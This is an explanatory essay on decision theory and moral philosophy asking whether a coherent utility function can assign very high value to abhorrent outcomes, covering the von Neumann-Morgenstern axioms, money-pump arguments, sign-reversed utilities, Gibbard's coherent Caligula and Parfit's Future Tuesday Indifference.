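# Can a utility function coherently give very high value to abhorrent outcomes?

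## Utility functions, coherent preferences and the meaning of a very high value

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that an agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Economists use these functions to describe how people choose under risk, philosophers use them to study what makes choices consistent, and some AI researchers use them to describe or specify the goals of artificial agents. Could such a function, without contradiction, assign a very high number to an outcome that nearly all humans would rank among the worst, such as mass suffering? If so, what would the agent's other preferences have to be?

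Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a utility function can coherently give very high value to abhorrent outcomes. Some hold that an agent can coherently rank outcomes in any order. Others think certain preferences are irrational, or even unintelligible, even when they are formally consistent. A third group accepts any ranking but objects to values of unlimited size, and a fourth doubts that utility functions are a good model of AI goals. Much of the disagreement depends on what "coherent" and "very high" mean. Both have fairly exact meanings in the theory that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

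### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book defending the standard theory, Gustafsson (2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. "Mass suffering" is therefore shorthand for a fuller description, which would include how many beings suffer, for how long, and anything else that matters to the agent. The running example uses three such outcomes: S, a world of mass suffering; E, an empty world; and F, a flourishing world.

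A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The notation pA + (1−p)B means the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The prizes A and B can themselves be lotteries, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B means that the agent is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B means that one or the other holds.

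The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes two views of what a preference is. One, popular among economists, is that preferences are just choices or dispositions to choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead think a preference is a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, and that this judgement explains the choice. The mathematics is the same on both views, but the difference matters to the question of whether an agent could really prefer S.

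### The four axioms

Preferences over lotteries are coherent, in the sense used here, if they satisfy four conditions.

*Completeness* requires that for any lotteries A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, so the agent can compare any two lotteries. Someone with no view at all on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty violates this condition, but someone who finds the two equally good does not.

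*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam must prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam.

*Continuity* requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1−p)C ∼ B for some probability p. However bad C is, a small enough chance of it is acceptable in exchange for a chance of something better than B. Many people deny that they would risk death for $10, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they have dropped.

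*Independence*: for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing A and B with the same chance of the same third option doesn't change the preference between them. If the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

People break the independence condition more easily than one might expect. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both sides, so the preference should not have flipped.

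The "if and only if" in that condition is necessary. Suppose an agent regards certain death as worse than everything else but is indifferent among all lotteries with any chance of survival, whether 1% or 100%. This agent satisfies the other three conditions and a one-directional version of independence ("if A ≽ B, then the mixture with A ≽ the mixture with B"). But no expected-utility function fits its preferences, because a higher chance of survival would have to mean a higher expected utility.

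The usual argument for obeying these conditions is that an agent who breaks them will, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have had for free. Gustafsson opens with a case that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. A candidate holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C) to A because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) to C because it carries more prestige for only a little less money, and she prefers A to B for the same reason. Her preferences form a cycle: A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a last $20 to swap B for A. She now holds the contract she started with and has lost $60. The dean can then repeat the swaps, which makes her a money pump.

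An obvious reply is that a candidate who knew the dean's whole plan would not go along with it. Reasoning backwards, she would see that she will pay for the final swap, so accepting B would leave her with A and less money, and she would do better to stop at C. Gustafsson concedes that foresight defeats this version of the argument, but *Money-Pump Arguments* contains another that works even against a candidate with foresight. The dean makes up to three offers and stops as soon as the candidate accepts one. She can pay a small fee at once and keep A. If she declines, she can swap A for B, and if she declines that too, she can swap A for C. She knows she would take the last offer, because she prefers C to A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus the fee. As long as the fee is small, she prefers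 A minus the fee, so she pays, even though she could have kept A for nothing by declining all three offers.

Gustafsson's argument works with anything the agent would rather not lose, so an agent with a taste for suffering could give up a little suffering instead of money. If it preferred S to E, E to F and F to S, a trader could exploit it exactly as the dean exploits the candidate. If it preferred S to F instead, with the other two preferences unchanged, the trader would have no cycle to exploit. The argument is directed at the structure of the preferences, not at the preference for S over an empty world, which both agents share.

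Gustafsson finds money-pump arguments of this sort for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Whether these arguments show that a rational agent must obey the axioms is disputed.

### The representation theorem

What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved is that the four axioms and expected utility come to the same thing. For a lottery L that yields outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

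EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

An agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all lotteries L and M, L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

One direction of the proof starts from preferences and constructs the utilities. Completeness and transitivity let us rank the outcomes from worst to best, and we assign 0 to the worst and 1 to the best. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a gamble between the best and the worst that the agent finds exactly as good. The chance of the best in that gamble is the outcome's utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's holiday example, Cardiff is the traveller's best outcome and Amsterdam her worst. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4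 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. To evaluate a more complicated lottery, we replace each prize with its matching gamble. By independence, the agent is indifferent to the replacement. If we also assume that only the overall probabilities matter, not the number of stages, the result reduces to a single gamble between the best and the worst outcome. The chance of the best in that gamble is the original lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

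The other direction, from numbers to preferences, is easier to prove and matters more for abhorrent outcomes. Let u be any function from a finite list of outcomes to real numbers, and let an agent prefer lotteries with higher expected utility. Its preferences are complete and transitive because the real numbers are totally ordered. They are also continuous, meaning that whenever EU(A) ≥ EU(B) ≥ EU(C), the agent is indifferent between B and some mixture pA + (1−p)C. If EU(A) > EU(C), then p = (EU(B) − EU(C)) / (EU(A) − EU(C)), and if EU(A) = EU(C), any p works. The preferences satisfy independence because mixing A and B with the same chance of C, so that each keeps probability p > 0, multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by p and leaves its sign unchanged. The proof doesn't depend on what the outcomes are, but it does require each lottery to have finitely many of them,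 since with infinitely many an expected utility may not exist.

These two directions match two ways of thinking about utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes. One can take preferences as basic and derive the utility function from them, as an economist does when observing a consumer, or take utilities as basic and derive from them what the agent ought to prefer. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, takes the second approach. He proposes that designers instruct AI systems through utility functions, partly because a function can express the preferences behind a set of rules and also resolve conflicts among the rules. Someone then chooses the utilities, and if the system maximises expected utility, its preferences are automatically coherent.

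### How high is "very high"?

The recipe's first step, giving 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, was arbitrary. Any other two numbers would work, provided the best outcome got the larger one. If the traveller's utility is 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, it is 4 for Bangkok, which is still three quarters of the way from worst to best. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, then so does every function of the form a·u + b where a is positive, and no other function does. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but a must be positive because a negative multiplier would reverse the ranking.

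It follows that "utility one million", "positive utility" and "twice the utility" mean nothing on their own. *Decision Theory FAQ*, crazy88's introduction for general readers, gives the example of three outcomes with utilities 0, 6 and 12. We can conclude that, for this agent, the step from 0 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 12, but not that the outcome at 12 is twice as good as the one at 6. The ratio between two differences in utility stays the same whatever zero and unit we choose.

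A very high value, then, is a utility whose distance from the agent's other outcomes is large compared with the distances among those others. Let an agent have u(S) = 1000, u(E) = 1 and u(F) = 0. The relevant ratio is

(u(S) − u(E)) / (u(E) − u(F)) = 999 / 1 = 999.

The ratio has a direct meaning in terms of choices. Offer the agent an empty world for certain, or a gamble with probability p of mass suffering and otherwise a flourishing world. The gamble has expected utility 1000p + 0(1−p) = 1000p, and the empty world has expected utility 1. The agent therefore gives up the certain E for any gamble between S and F with more than a 0.1% chance of S. At a 1% chance the gamble is worth 10 to it, ten times the distance from F to E, even though in 99 cases out of 100 it ends up with F, the outcome it likes least. Whatever the numbers, the threshold is

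p* = (u(E) − u(F)) / (u(S) − u(F)),

and the following table shows what moves it.

| Change to the function | u(S) | u(E) | u(F) | Chance of S above which the agent gives up E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Multiply every number by a million | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Subtract 1,000 from every number | 0 | −999 | −1,000 | 0.1% |
| Raise u(S) alone | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.0001% |
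| Lower u(S) alone | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Multiplying every utility by a million gives S a frighteningly large number but changes none of the agent's choices. Subtracting 1,000 from every utility gives S a utility of zero and every other outcome a negative utility, but the agent prefers S just as strongly as before. The last row changes only the utility of S, and this does affect the agent's choices. The agent still ranks S, mass suffering, first, but it now needs a better than even chance of S before it will give up E, so it no longer gives S a very high value.

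The agent's ranking of the other outcomes is independent of the very high value it gives mass suffering. If the numbers for E and F are swapped, so that u(F) = 1 and u(E) = 0, the agent shares the ordinary human preference for a flourishing world over an empty one. It would still prefer a gamble with a 0.2% chance of mass suffering and a 99.8% chance of an empty world to guaranteed flourishing.

This notion of a very high value has two limits. An agent that has preferences over S and F alone can prefer S, but it cannot value S highly or slightly, because with only two outcomes there is no ratio to take. Whether S has a very high value also depends on which other outcomes are considered. If we add a fourth outcome at −1,000,000, the large gap between S and E becomes small compared with the gap between F and the new outcome, even though the agent's choices among S, E and F have not changed.

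A very high utility for S does not imply that an agent craves suffering intensely. As crazy88 notes, decision utility is neither happiness nor the "total utility" of utilitarian moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point with two people who have identical preferences over every lottery. The options might range from living hell to a dream come true for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other, and their choices would never reveal the difference. So without further assumptions, we can't say that one agent wants S more than another agent wants F, only how large a risk of F the first agent will run for a chance of S.

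### What "coherent" can mean

Someone who asks whether an agent could coherently give S a very high value may be asking whether the preferences obey the axioms, whether they are rational or intelligible in some wider sense, or whether a real system would have them.

The preferences of the agent with u(S) = 1000 come from a function on finitely many outcomes, so they satisfy the axioms by the second direction of the theorem.

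Decision theorists mostly set aside rationality in a wider sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard theory as "a minimal account of rationality", one that puts aside questions about appropriate desires and reasonable beliefs. For rationality in the wider sense, it matters which of the two readings of preference we adopt. If preferring S only means being disposed to choose it, there seems to be little about the preference that could be unintelligible. But if it means judging S more desirable, we can ask what the agent could find desirable in S, and whether this is really a judgement if there is no answer.

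Structure and content cannot be completely separated, though. The candidate with circular preferences might object that contract A, when she has paid for it but could have kept it for free, is a different outcome from plain A, so she has no cycle. If we allow every redescription of this kind, no pattern of choice will ever violate the axioms. *Money-Pump Arguments* blocks this move by treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. So even a defender of the formal theory needs some view about which preferences are rational before the axioms have any force. This is a weak constraint on content. It bars an agent from caring about certain differences, and the difference between mass suffering and a flourishing world is hardly one of them. Condemning the preference for S over F would take a separate argument.

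The theorem does not establish whether a real system would have such preferences, which is partly an empirical question. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a forum post that explains the axioms, states that if an agent always pushes the future the same way, it must be maximising some expected utility. We need other evidence to show that a given machine steers consistently in any direction, let alone towards S. An old objection holds that software has no goals and only its human operator does. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, accepts this objection for calculators and compilers but not for AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. He finds it increasingly useful to predict these agents by treating them as if they had beliefs and aims, an approach that the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. He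 observes that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine does not treat this usefulness as proof, and he thinks a proper reply to the objection would need definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether a given system has any.

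## The view that coherence permits any ranking of outcomes

The four axioms apply to every outcome in the same way, whatever it contains. Some philosophers conclude that the axioms restrict only the pattern of an agent's preferences, not what it prefers, so an agent can coherently rank mass suffering first as long as its other preferences fit. The idea that coherence doesn't limit what an agent can prefer is about two centuries older than the axioms.

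### Hume on reason and preference

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that it is not contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". He said the same of choosing his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort, so he was not defending selfishness.

Hume starts from the premise that reason discovers truth and falsehood. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but a passion, his word for a desire or emotion, represents nothing and so cannot conflict with the truth. He thinks a passion can be called unreasonable only when it depends on believing in something that doesn't exist, or when the person chooses means that won't achieve the end. In both cases the mistake is in the belief. For example, someone who wants a fruit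 because she expects it to taste wonderful stops wanting it once she learns that it doesn't.

By this test, an agent can be corrected if it wants S, the world of mass suffering, because it thinks the victims secretly enjoy themselves. But an agent that wants S while knowing exactly what the victims feel has made no mistake that Hume recognises.

Hume claims that his anger refers to other objects no more than his being over five feet tall does. This is hard to accept, because people are usually angry with someone about something. A defender of the argument needs only the weaker claim that wanting S, though directed at S, need not include any claim about S that could turn out to be false. This reply won't persuade anyone who thinks that preferring S means judging it more desirable, since a judgement can be mistaken.

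Hume's argument also seems to prove more than a decision theorist would want. He thinks it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good. By the same argument, circular preferences do not seem contrary to reason either. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, none of the three preferences is a claim that could be false. A modern Humean therefore needs another account of what is wrong with incoherence.

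In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Allan Gibbard (2006) treats judgements about what to do as something like plans. Plans to spend today in a lecture hall and on top of Mount Kenya are inconsistent because nobody can carry out both. More generally, a set of plans and beliefs is inconsistent if no combination of a complete plan for every contingency and a way the world might be fits them all. Such inconsistency is a fault in the plans whatever they aim at.

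Gibbard assumes that the axioms of standard decision theory are, or nearly are, demands of consistency in this sense, though he grants that experts dispute this. Anyone who satisfies the axioms acts as if maximising expected value on some scale. Gibbard therefore says that Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian who thought that only pleasure was good, was right "at least formally", because such a scale exists, though it could measure pain just as well as pleasure.

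### Reversing a utility function

Any utility function on finitely many outcomes produces coherent preferences. Sign reversal, which replaces u with −u, supports the same conclusion and is harder to dismiss, because it starts with an agent whose preferences nobody would object to.

Suppose a humane agent has coherent preferences. We can define a reversed agent that weakly prefers A to B exactly when the humane agent weakly prefers B to A. The two agents are indifferent between the same options, and the reversed agent's preferences satisfy the same coherence axioms.

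*Completeness.* For any lotteries A and B, the humane agent has B ≽ A or A ≽ B, so the reversed agent has A ≽* B or B ≽* A.

*Transitivity.* Suppose A ≽* B and B ≽* C. Then B ≽ A and C ≽ B. The humane agent's preferences are transitive, so C ≽ A, which means A ≽* C.

The reversed agent's preferences also satisfy continuity. If A ≽* B ≽* C, then C ≽ B ≽ A, so by continuity there is a probability p at which the humane agent is indifferent between B and pC + (1−p)A. With q = 1−p, the same mixture is qA + (1−q)C, and the reversed agent is also indifferent between it and B.

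*Independence.* For any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, the humane agent has B ≽ A if and only if pB + (1−p)C ≽ pA + (1−p)C. For the reversed agent, this means that A ≽* B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽* pB + (1−p)C.

If u represents the humane agent's preferences, then −u represents the reversed agent's, since changing the sign of every utility changes the sign of every expected utility. Reversal also creates no new opportunities for exploitation by circular trades, because any cycle that works on the reversed agent would work on the humane agent in the opposite direction.

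Reversing the signs of the values in the running example gives −1000 for mass suffering, −1 for an empty world and 0 for a flourishing world. An agent with these values is fairly recognisable. She likes a flourishing world best and thinks an empty one slightly worse and mass suffering far worse. Given a choice between the empty world and a gamble between flourishing and mass suffering, she refuses the gamble if the risk of mass suffering is above 0.1%. The original agent accepts the gamble exactly when she refuses it. Anyone who thinks the axioms exclude the original agent has to explain why they don't exclude her as well.

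The same reasoning covers other rearrangements. We could swap S and F throughout a humane agent's preferences and leave everything else in place. Since the axioms held for all lotteries before the swap, they still hold after it. Because a coherent agent could be quite stupid, this conclusion is narrower than the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

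Coherence alone does not make suffering count against an outcome. Gibbard's lectures contain a good example of what an added condition can do, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It shows that ethical value is a weighted sum of individual benefits if three conditions hold: each person's expected benefit is coherent, the ethical ranking of prospects is coherent, and a prospect that is better for each person is ethically better.

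Gibbard imagines two people, Ida and Jay, whose levels of benefit are 9 and 1 under one social structure and 5 and 3 under another. The totals are 10 and 8. If we add a third structure that gives them 4 and 0, a ranking by total benefit puts it last. A ranking by *minus* total benefit puts it first, even though both people do worse under it than under either of the others. The reversed ranking is just as coherent as the original, and Ida's and Jay's own levels of benefit are unchanged. Only the condition about what is better for each person excludes it. Gibbard presents that condition as part of the idea that morality exists for the sake of human beings, which is a claim about what matters and does not follow from consistency.

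### Caligula and other coherent eccentrics

The best-known example of a coherent agent with an abhorrent goal is also Gibbard's. In a 1999 article on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, he discussed an "ideally coherent Caligula", an agent who aims at the suffering of others and is named after the Roman emperor with a reputation for sadism. The usual grounds for calling such a person confused don't apply to this Caligula, because he isn't mistaken about what his victims feel and his plans don't defeat one another. For example, if he believes the dead cannot suffer, he tries to keep his victims alive.

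Caligula may have no reason for his goal, but it isn't clear that the rest of us have reasons for ours. In his lectures Gibbard considers someone deciding whether to go out for cigarettes. She may count the chance that smoking would make her suffer as a reason against it, but have no further reason why suffering counts against anything. Gibbard calls this an intuition, meaning only that she confidently weighs suffering against the act without a further reason. He thinks all planning eventually rests on such intuitions. Caligula's does too, except that he weighs other people's suffering in favour of an act.

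Gibbard says that his account of moral concepts leaves room for "any coherent answer whatever" to questions of right and wrong, and that many answers are coherent. This does not make every starting point equally good. On his account, whether to trust an intuition is a question about how to live, and nearly everyone will decide not to trust Caligula's intuitions, though Caligula can decide to trust them without contradicting himself.

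The philosopher Sharon Street argues that what an agent has reason to do depends on what that agent already values, and that having values does not by itself commit anyone to particular moral conclusions. If Caligula's values really are coherent and favour torture, then on her view he has reason to torture people. She defends the view using agents she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, who include Caligula and a hedonist, invented by Derek Parfit, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog reply to Street, interprets the hedonist's case differently.

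Many philosophers regard this consequence as an objection to Street's view. Street accepts it, and the subtitle of her 2009 paper on Parfit's hedonist includes the phrase "the contingency of what matters". The objection works only if an ideally coherent Caligula is possible, so critics who raise it grant that an agent can coherently place a very high value on abhorrent outcomes. Korsgaard does not accept this, because she thinks that some moral judgements hold from every agent's point of view.

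Street's notion of coherence is also more demanding than the four axioms, because it concerns how well an agent's judgements about reasons withstand scrutiny in light of one another. An agent that believed its own goal was worthless could satisfy the axioms but would fail her test. The sign-reversal proof shows that Caligula's preferences over lotteries can satisfy the axioms, but not that a mind could hold those preferences and endorse them on reflection. For that further claim, Street has to rely on our ability to imagine the character in detail.

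### How a utility function can value suffering

Caligula's goal is one of several that can lead an agent to rank a world of mass suffering highest. We can test whether an agent values suffering for its own sake by offering it a choice between two worlds that contain different amounts of suffering but are alike in everything else it cares about. The table shows the result for four kinds of utility function.

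| Form of the goal | Example | Which of the two worlds the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive term in a weighted sum | u = art + 0.01 × number of sufferers | The one with more suffering |
| Reversed copy of a human's values | u = −h, where h represents the human | The one with more suffering, if the human prefers less |
| Spite | u = own payoff − λ × others' payoffs | The one with more suffering, if suffering lowers others' payoffs |
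| Neutral target | u = tonnes of steel | Neither |

In a *weighted sum*, the agent values suffering as one good among others. Whether such a function gives mass suffering a very high value depends on how much suffering there could be as well as on the weight. Suppose the number of sufferers has a weight of 0.01 and art can add at most 100 to the total. If there could be eight billion sufferers, suffering could add 80 million, and art would hardly matter. If there could never be more than 1,000 sufferers, suffering would add at most 10.

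Caligula is the limiting case, in which every other weight is zero. His ranking differs slightly from the running example because he prefers the flourishing world F to the empty world E. F presumably contains some suffering, and E contains none. An agent with u(E) = 1 and u(F) = 0 must be averse to flourishing itself.

A *reversed copy* of a human's values would give very high value to abhorrent outcomes. If the human thinks friendship and knowledge are good, the copy counts both as bad. If the human thinks suffering is bad in itself, the copy counts it as good in itself. If the human thinks suffering is bad only because it makes people less productive, the copy counts it as good only as a means to low productivity.

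Reversal places S far above the other outcomes only if the human placed it far below them. Suppose the human cares enormously about flourishing and sees little difference between the alternatives, with h(F) = 1000, h(E) = 1 and h(S) = 0. The reversed values are −1000, −1 and 0. The copy ranks mass suffering first, but only slightly above E, and its strongest preference is to avoid flourishing.

*Spite* is a preference for other people to do badly. A spiteful agent could have the utility function u = x − λy, where x is its own payoff, y is the total payoff of everyone else, and λ is a positive number that measures how spiteful it is. The agent will give up c to make others lose d whenever c < λd. With λ = 0.5, it would give up $40 to make a stranger lose $100, but it wouldn't give up $60. It would pay up to $50,000 to make a thousand strangers lose $100 each, so moderate spite towards each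 person can add up to a very high value for a disaster that affects everyone.

A spiteful agent values other people's loss for its own sake, and suffering is only one kind of loss. If the payoffs measure wellbeing, the agent is as pleased when someone misses out on ten units of joy as when someone sinks ten units deeper into misery. If the payoffs are sums of money, any suffering is a side effect. The agent may be horrified by its own pain. The formula also requires payoffs on a common scale, such as money or some measure of wellbeing. Utilities from the representation theorem are unsuitable because their unit is arbitrary, yet doubling the numbers for the other people would double their weight in the agent's choices.

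One version of spite can fail to define a utility function. Suppose two agents each resent the other's *utility* rather than the other's payoff, so that u₁ = x₁ − λu₂ and u₂ = x₂ − λu₁. If λ is below 1, the equations have the solution u₁ = (x₁ − λx₂) / (1 − λ²), which is ordinary spite on a different scale. If λ is 1, they imply that u₁ + u₂ equals both x₁ and x₂, which is impossible unless the two payoffs are equal. The failure comes from the circular definition rather than the spite, since u₁ = x₁ − x₂ expresses equally strong spite and is coherent.

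A *neutral target* is a goal that has nothing to do with suffering. Suppose an agent wants as much steel as possible, and the most productive arrangement is forced labour on a vast scale. The agent gives that world a very high value because of the steel. It would switch at once to a painless process that yielded one more tonne, whereas Caligula would make sacrifices to prevent the change. But the steel agent would not give up a single tonne to end the suffering. The outcome is abhorrent even though the agent is indifferent to everything that makes humans rank it so low.

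### What the agent's other preferences must be like

The axioms do constrain agents, including people with ordinary aims. Gibbard discusses a puzzle, which he credits to Richard Zeckhauser, about being forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four, but standard decision theory implies that they should pay more to remove one of four.

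With four bullets, you survive two times in six. You would have the same chance if you played first with three bullets and then, if you survived, with two, since 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Removing one of the four bullets raises your chance of survival to 1/2, and so does removing both bullets from the second round of the two-round game. If money is of no use to you once you are dead, the two purchases are worth the same. You should therefore pay as much to remove one bullet of four as to remove both of two, which is surely more than you would pay to remove a single bullet.

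Gibbard admits that strong intuitions conflict here and doesn't claim to have settled the dispute. But if the axioms are correct, a typical respondent, who wants only to stay alive and keep her savings, is incoherent, and Caligula could avoid that incoherence.

Caligula's preferences must pass the same kind of check. Consider eleven outcomes that differ only in how many people suffer, from none to ten. Suppose an agent prefers each outcome to the one with one more sufferer. By transitivity, it prefers every other outcome to ten sufferers, so it cannot also rank ten highest. If it also preferred ten sufferers to none, its preferences would form a cycle, and a trader could exploit it as the dean exploited the candidate.

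However, the agent can keep most of these preferences. Let the utility of k sufferers be u(k) = −k for every k up to nine, and let u(10) = 1000. The resulting preferences are coherent. The agent still prefers one fewer sufferer at each of the nine steps from nine to none, but it now prefers ten sufferers to nine.

Ten sufferers now have a very high value, since the gap between ten and none is 1,000 while all the other outcomes lie within 9 of each other. If the agent must choose between a guarantee that nobody will suffer and a gamble that leads to ten sufferers with probability p and nine otherwise, it takes the gamble whenever p is above 9/1009, or about 0.9%. Anyone who saw only its choices among smaller numbers of sufferers would conclude that it was humane.

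The axioms don't require a reason for the tenth victim to be special, because none of them requires utility to change smoothly. There could be a reason, though, if the outcomes also differ in some other way. Perhaps ten forced labourers can complete a monument and nine cannot, and the agent assigns 1,000 to a finished monument and subtracts 1 for each sufferer. This agent disvalues suffering as such, since it would always prefer fewer sufferers if everything else stayed the same. It still prefers the monument with ten sufferers, at 990, to no monument and no sufferers, at 0. The transitivity argument therefore applies only to outcomes that are alike in every other respect the agent cares about.

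Coherence also constrains attitudes to risk. Suppose the agent in the running example refuses to trade a guaranteed empty world for a gamble with a 1% chance of mass suffering and a 99% chance of flourishing. The refusal contradicts its own values, because they imply that it should accept any such gamble where the chance of mass suffering is above 0.1%.

We can trace the contradiction to the axioms without mentioning utilities. An agent with these values is indifferent between E and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of S and a 99.9% chance of F. The 1% gamble is the same except that S replaces F in 0.9% of cases. The agent prefers S to F, so by independence it prefers the 1% gamble to the 0.1% gamble. By transitivity it then prefers the 1% gamble to E, which contradicts its earlier refusal to do so.

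The refusal alone would not prove to an observer that the agent is incoherent. If the agent is choosing by its preferences and believes the stated odds, refusing a 1% chance of S shows that u(S) is at most 100 on a scale where E is 1 and F is 0. An observer who had assumed a value of 1,000 should first doubt that assumption. To show incoherence, the observer would need a second choice that conflicts with the refusal, such as accepting a 0.2% chance of S on the same terms. A coherent agent can therefore value S as highly as it likes, but it cannot value S very highly and also refuse the gambles that such a value would justify.

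The same applies to any decent preferences the agent has. If its values for E and F are swapped, it prefers a flourishing world to an empty one. It might then have to choose between a 50% chance of mass suffering and otherwise an empty world, or a 49.8% chance of mass suffering and otherwise a flourishing world. The expected utilities are 500 and about 498.5, so it chooses the first. It gives up a 50.2% chance of a flourishing world to make mass suffering 0.2 percentage points more likely. Its preference for flourishing would decide the choice only if the two chances of mass suffering were within about 0.05 percentage points of each other, and that margin shrinks as the value of S rises.

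## The view that some preferences are irrational or unintelligible however coherent

False beliefs can be consistent, and many philosophers think preferences can go wrong in a similar way. On their view, an agent that ranks mass suffering first might be irrational even if it satisfies every axiom. Others suspect that such a preference makes so little sense that nobody could really have it.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

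The best-known example of a coherent preference that seems irrational comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pains and pleasures, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. He chooses an agonising operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is only a conventional name for a day.

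Suppose a man's utility function subtracts pain felt on any day except Tuesday, and he needs an operation that would cause 100 units of pain on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday. The utilities are 0 and −10, so he maximises utility by choosing the greater pain. This violates none of the axioms of utility theory. Parfit thinks it is plainly irrational, because the name of a day is no reason to care less about pain. If Parfit is right, Hume was wrong to think that a preference can be contrary to reason only when it rests on a false belief.

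In her 2009 reply, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", Sharon Street described the man in more detail to see whether he still looked irrational. Richard Chappell's answer, "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", sets out two versions of the man that she considered.

In one version, his preferences change at midnight. He is content with his appointment all Monday, but horrified by it on Tuesday morning. A clinic could charge him $20 on Monday to move the operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, then another $20 just after midnight to move it back. Although this resembles the dean's trick with the contracts, his preferences are coherent on each day. The conflict is between Monday's preferences and Tuesday's, as it might be between two people with different aims.

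In the other version, the man's indifference lasts through Tuesday itself. Street calls him Indy. Because of an odd evolutionary history, pain stops troubling Indy every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals, so his choice of a Tuesday operation no longer seems mad.

Chappell thinks Indy's preference seems sane only because Indy hardly suffers on Tuesdays. If his captors locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy might notice that he had stopped minding pain and conclude that it must be Tuesday. Parfit's man, by contrast, is supposed to feel pain the same way every day but discount some of it because of the day it falls on.

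Chappell offers Indy a choice to separate indifference to Tuesday suffering from detachment during it. A machine could make him fully experience intense suffering on Tuesday, after convincing him that it was Wednesday so that his usual detachment did not set in. Or it could give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all. If he picks Tuesday, he can no longer appeal to the detachment that made him seem reasonable.

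Chappell concludes that a man who chooses the worse agony because of its date still seems just as irrational, though he qualifies this with "intuitively". A defender of Street can answer that the critics have only an intuition. Few people would give it up for that reason, and Gibbard would say that every plan ultimately rests on some intuition.

If the Tuesday man is irrational, it is because he ignores a difference in pain on account of its date, which has nothing to do with how the pain feels. Caligula responds to how much people suffer, whatever the day, and differs from the rest of us only in preferring more suffering to less. Parfit's complaint better fits an agent who prefers fewer sufferers at every step up to nine but then gives the tenth a value of 1,000.

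Parfit's general explanation of the man's mistake is that the way agony feels gives everyone a reason to avoid it. This would count against Caligula too, since his victims' agony feels like his own. (Whether an intelligent agent would notice such a reason and act on it is a separate question.) But the Tuesday case supports Parfit's explanation only if no weaker one can explain the mistake.

David Sobel's argument against the man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays assumes less, because it doesn't require agony to be bad apart from anyone's dislike of it. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes the argument as part of a dispute among subjectivists, who think that all reasons come from what an agent desires or cares about. Many subjectivists, including Street, count only present desires, so on their view someone who does not care now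 about next week's agony has no reason now to prevent it. Sobel disagrees. He thinks that being in agony involves disliking it, so the agent will have a desire, and therefore a reason, to avoid it. He adds that, as a principle of rationality, if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to make getting it easier. The Tuesday man violates this principle.

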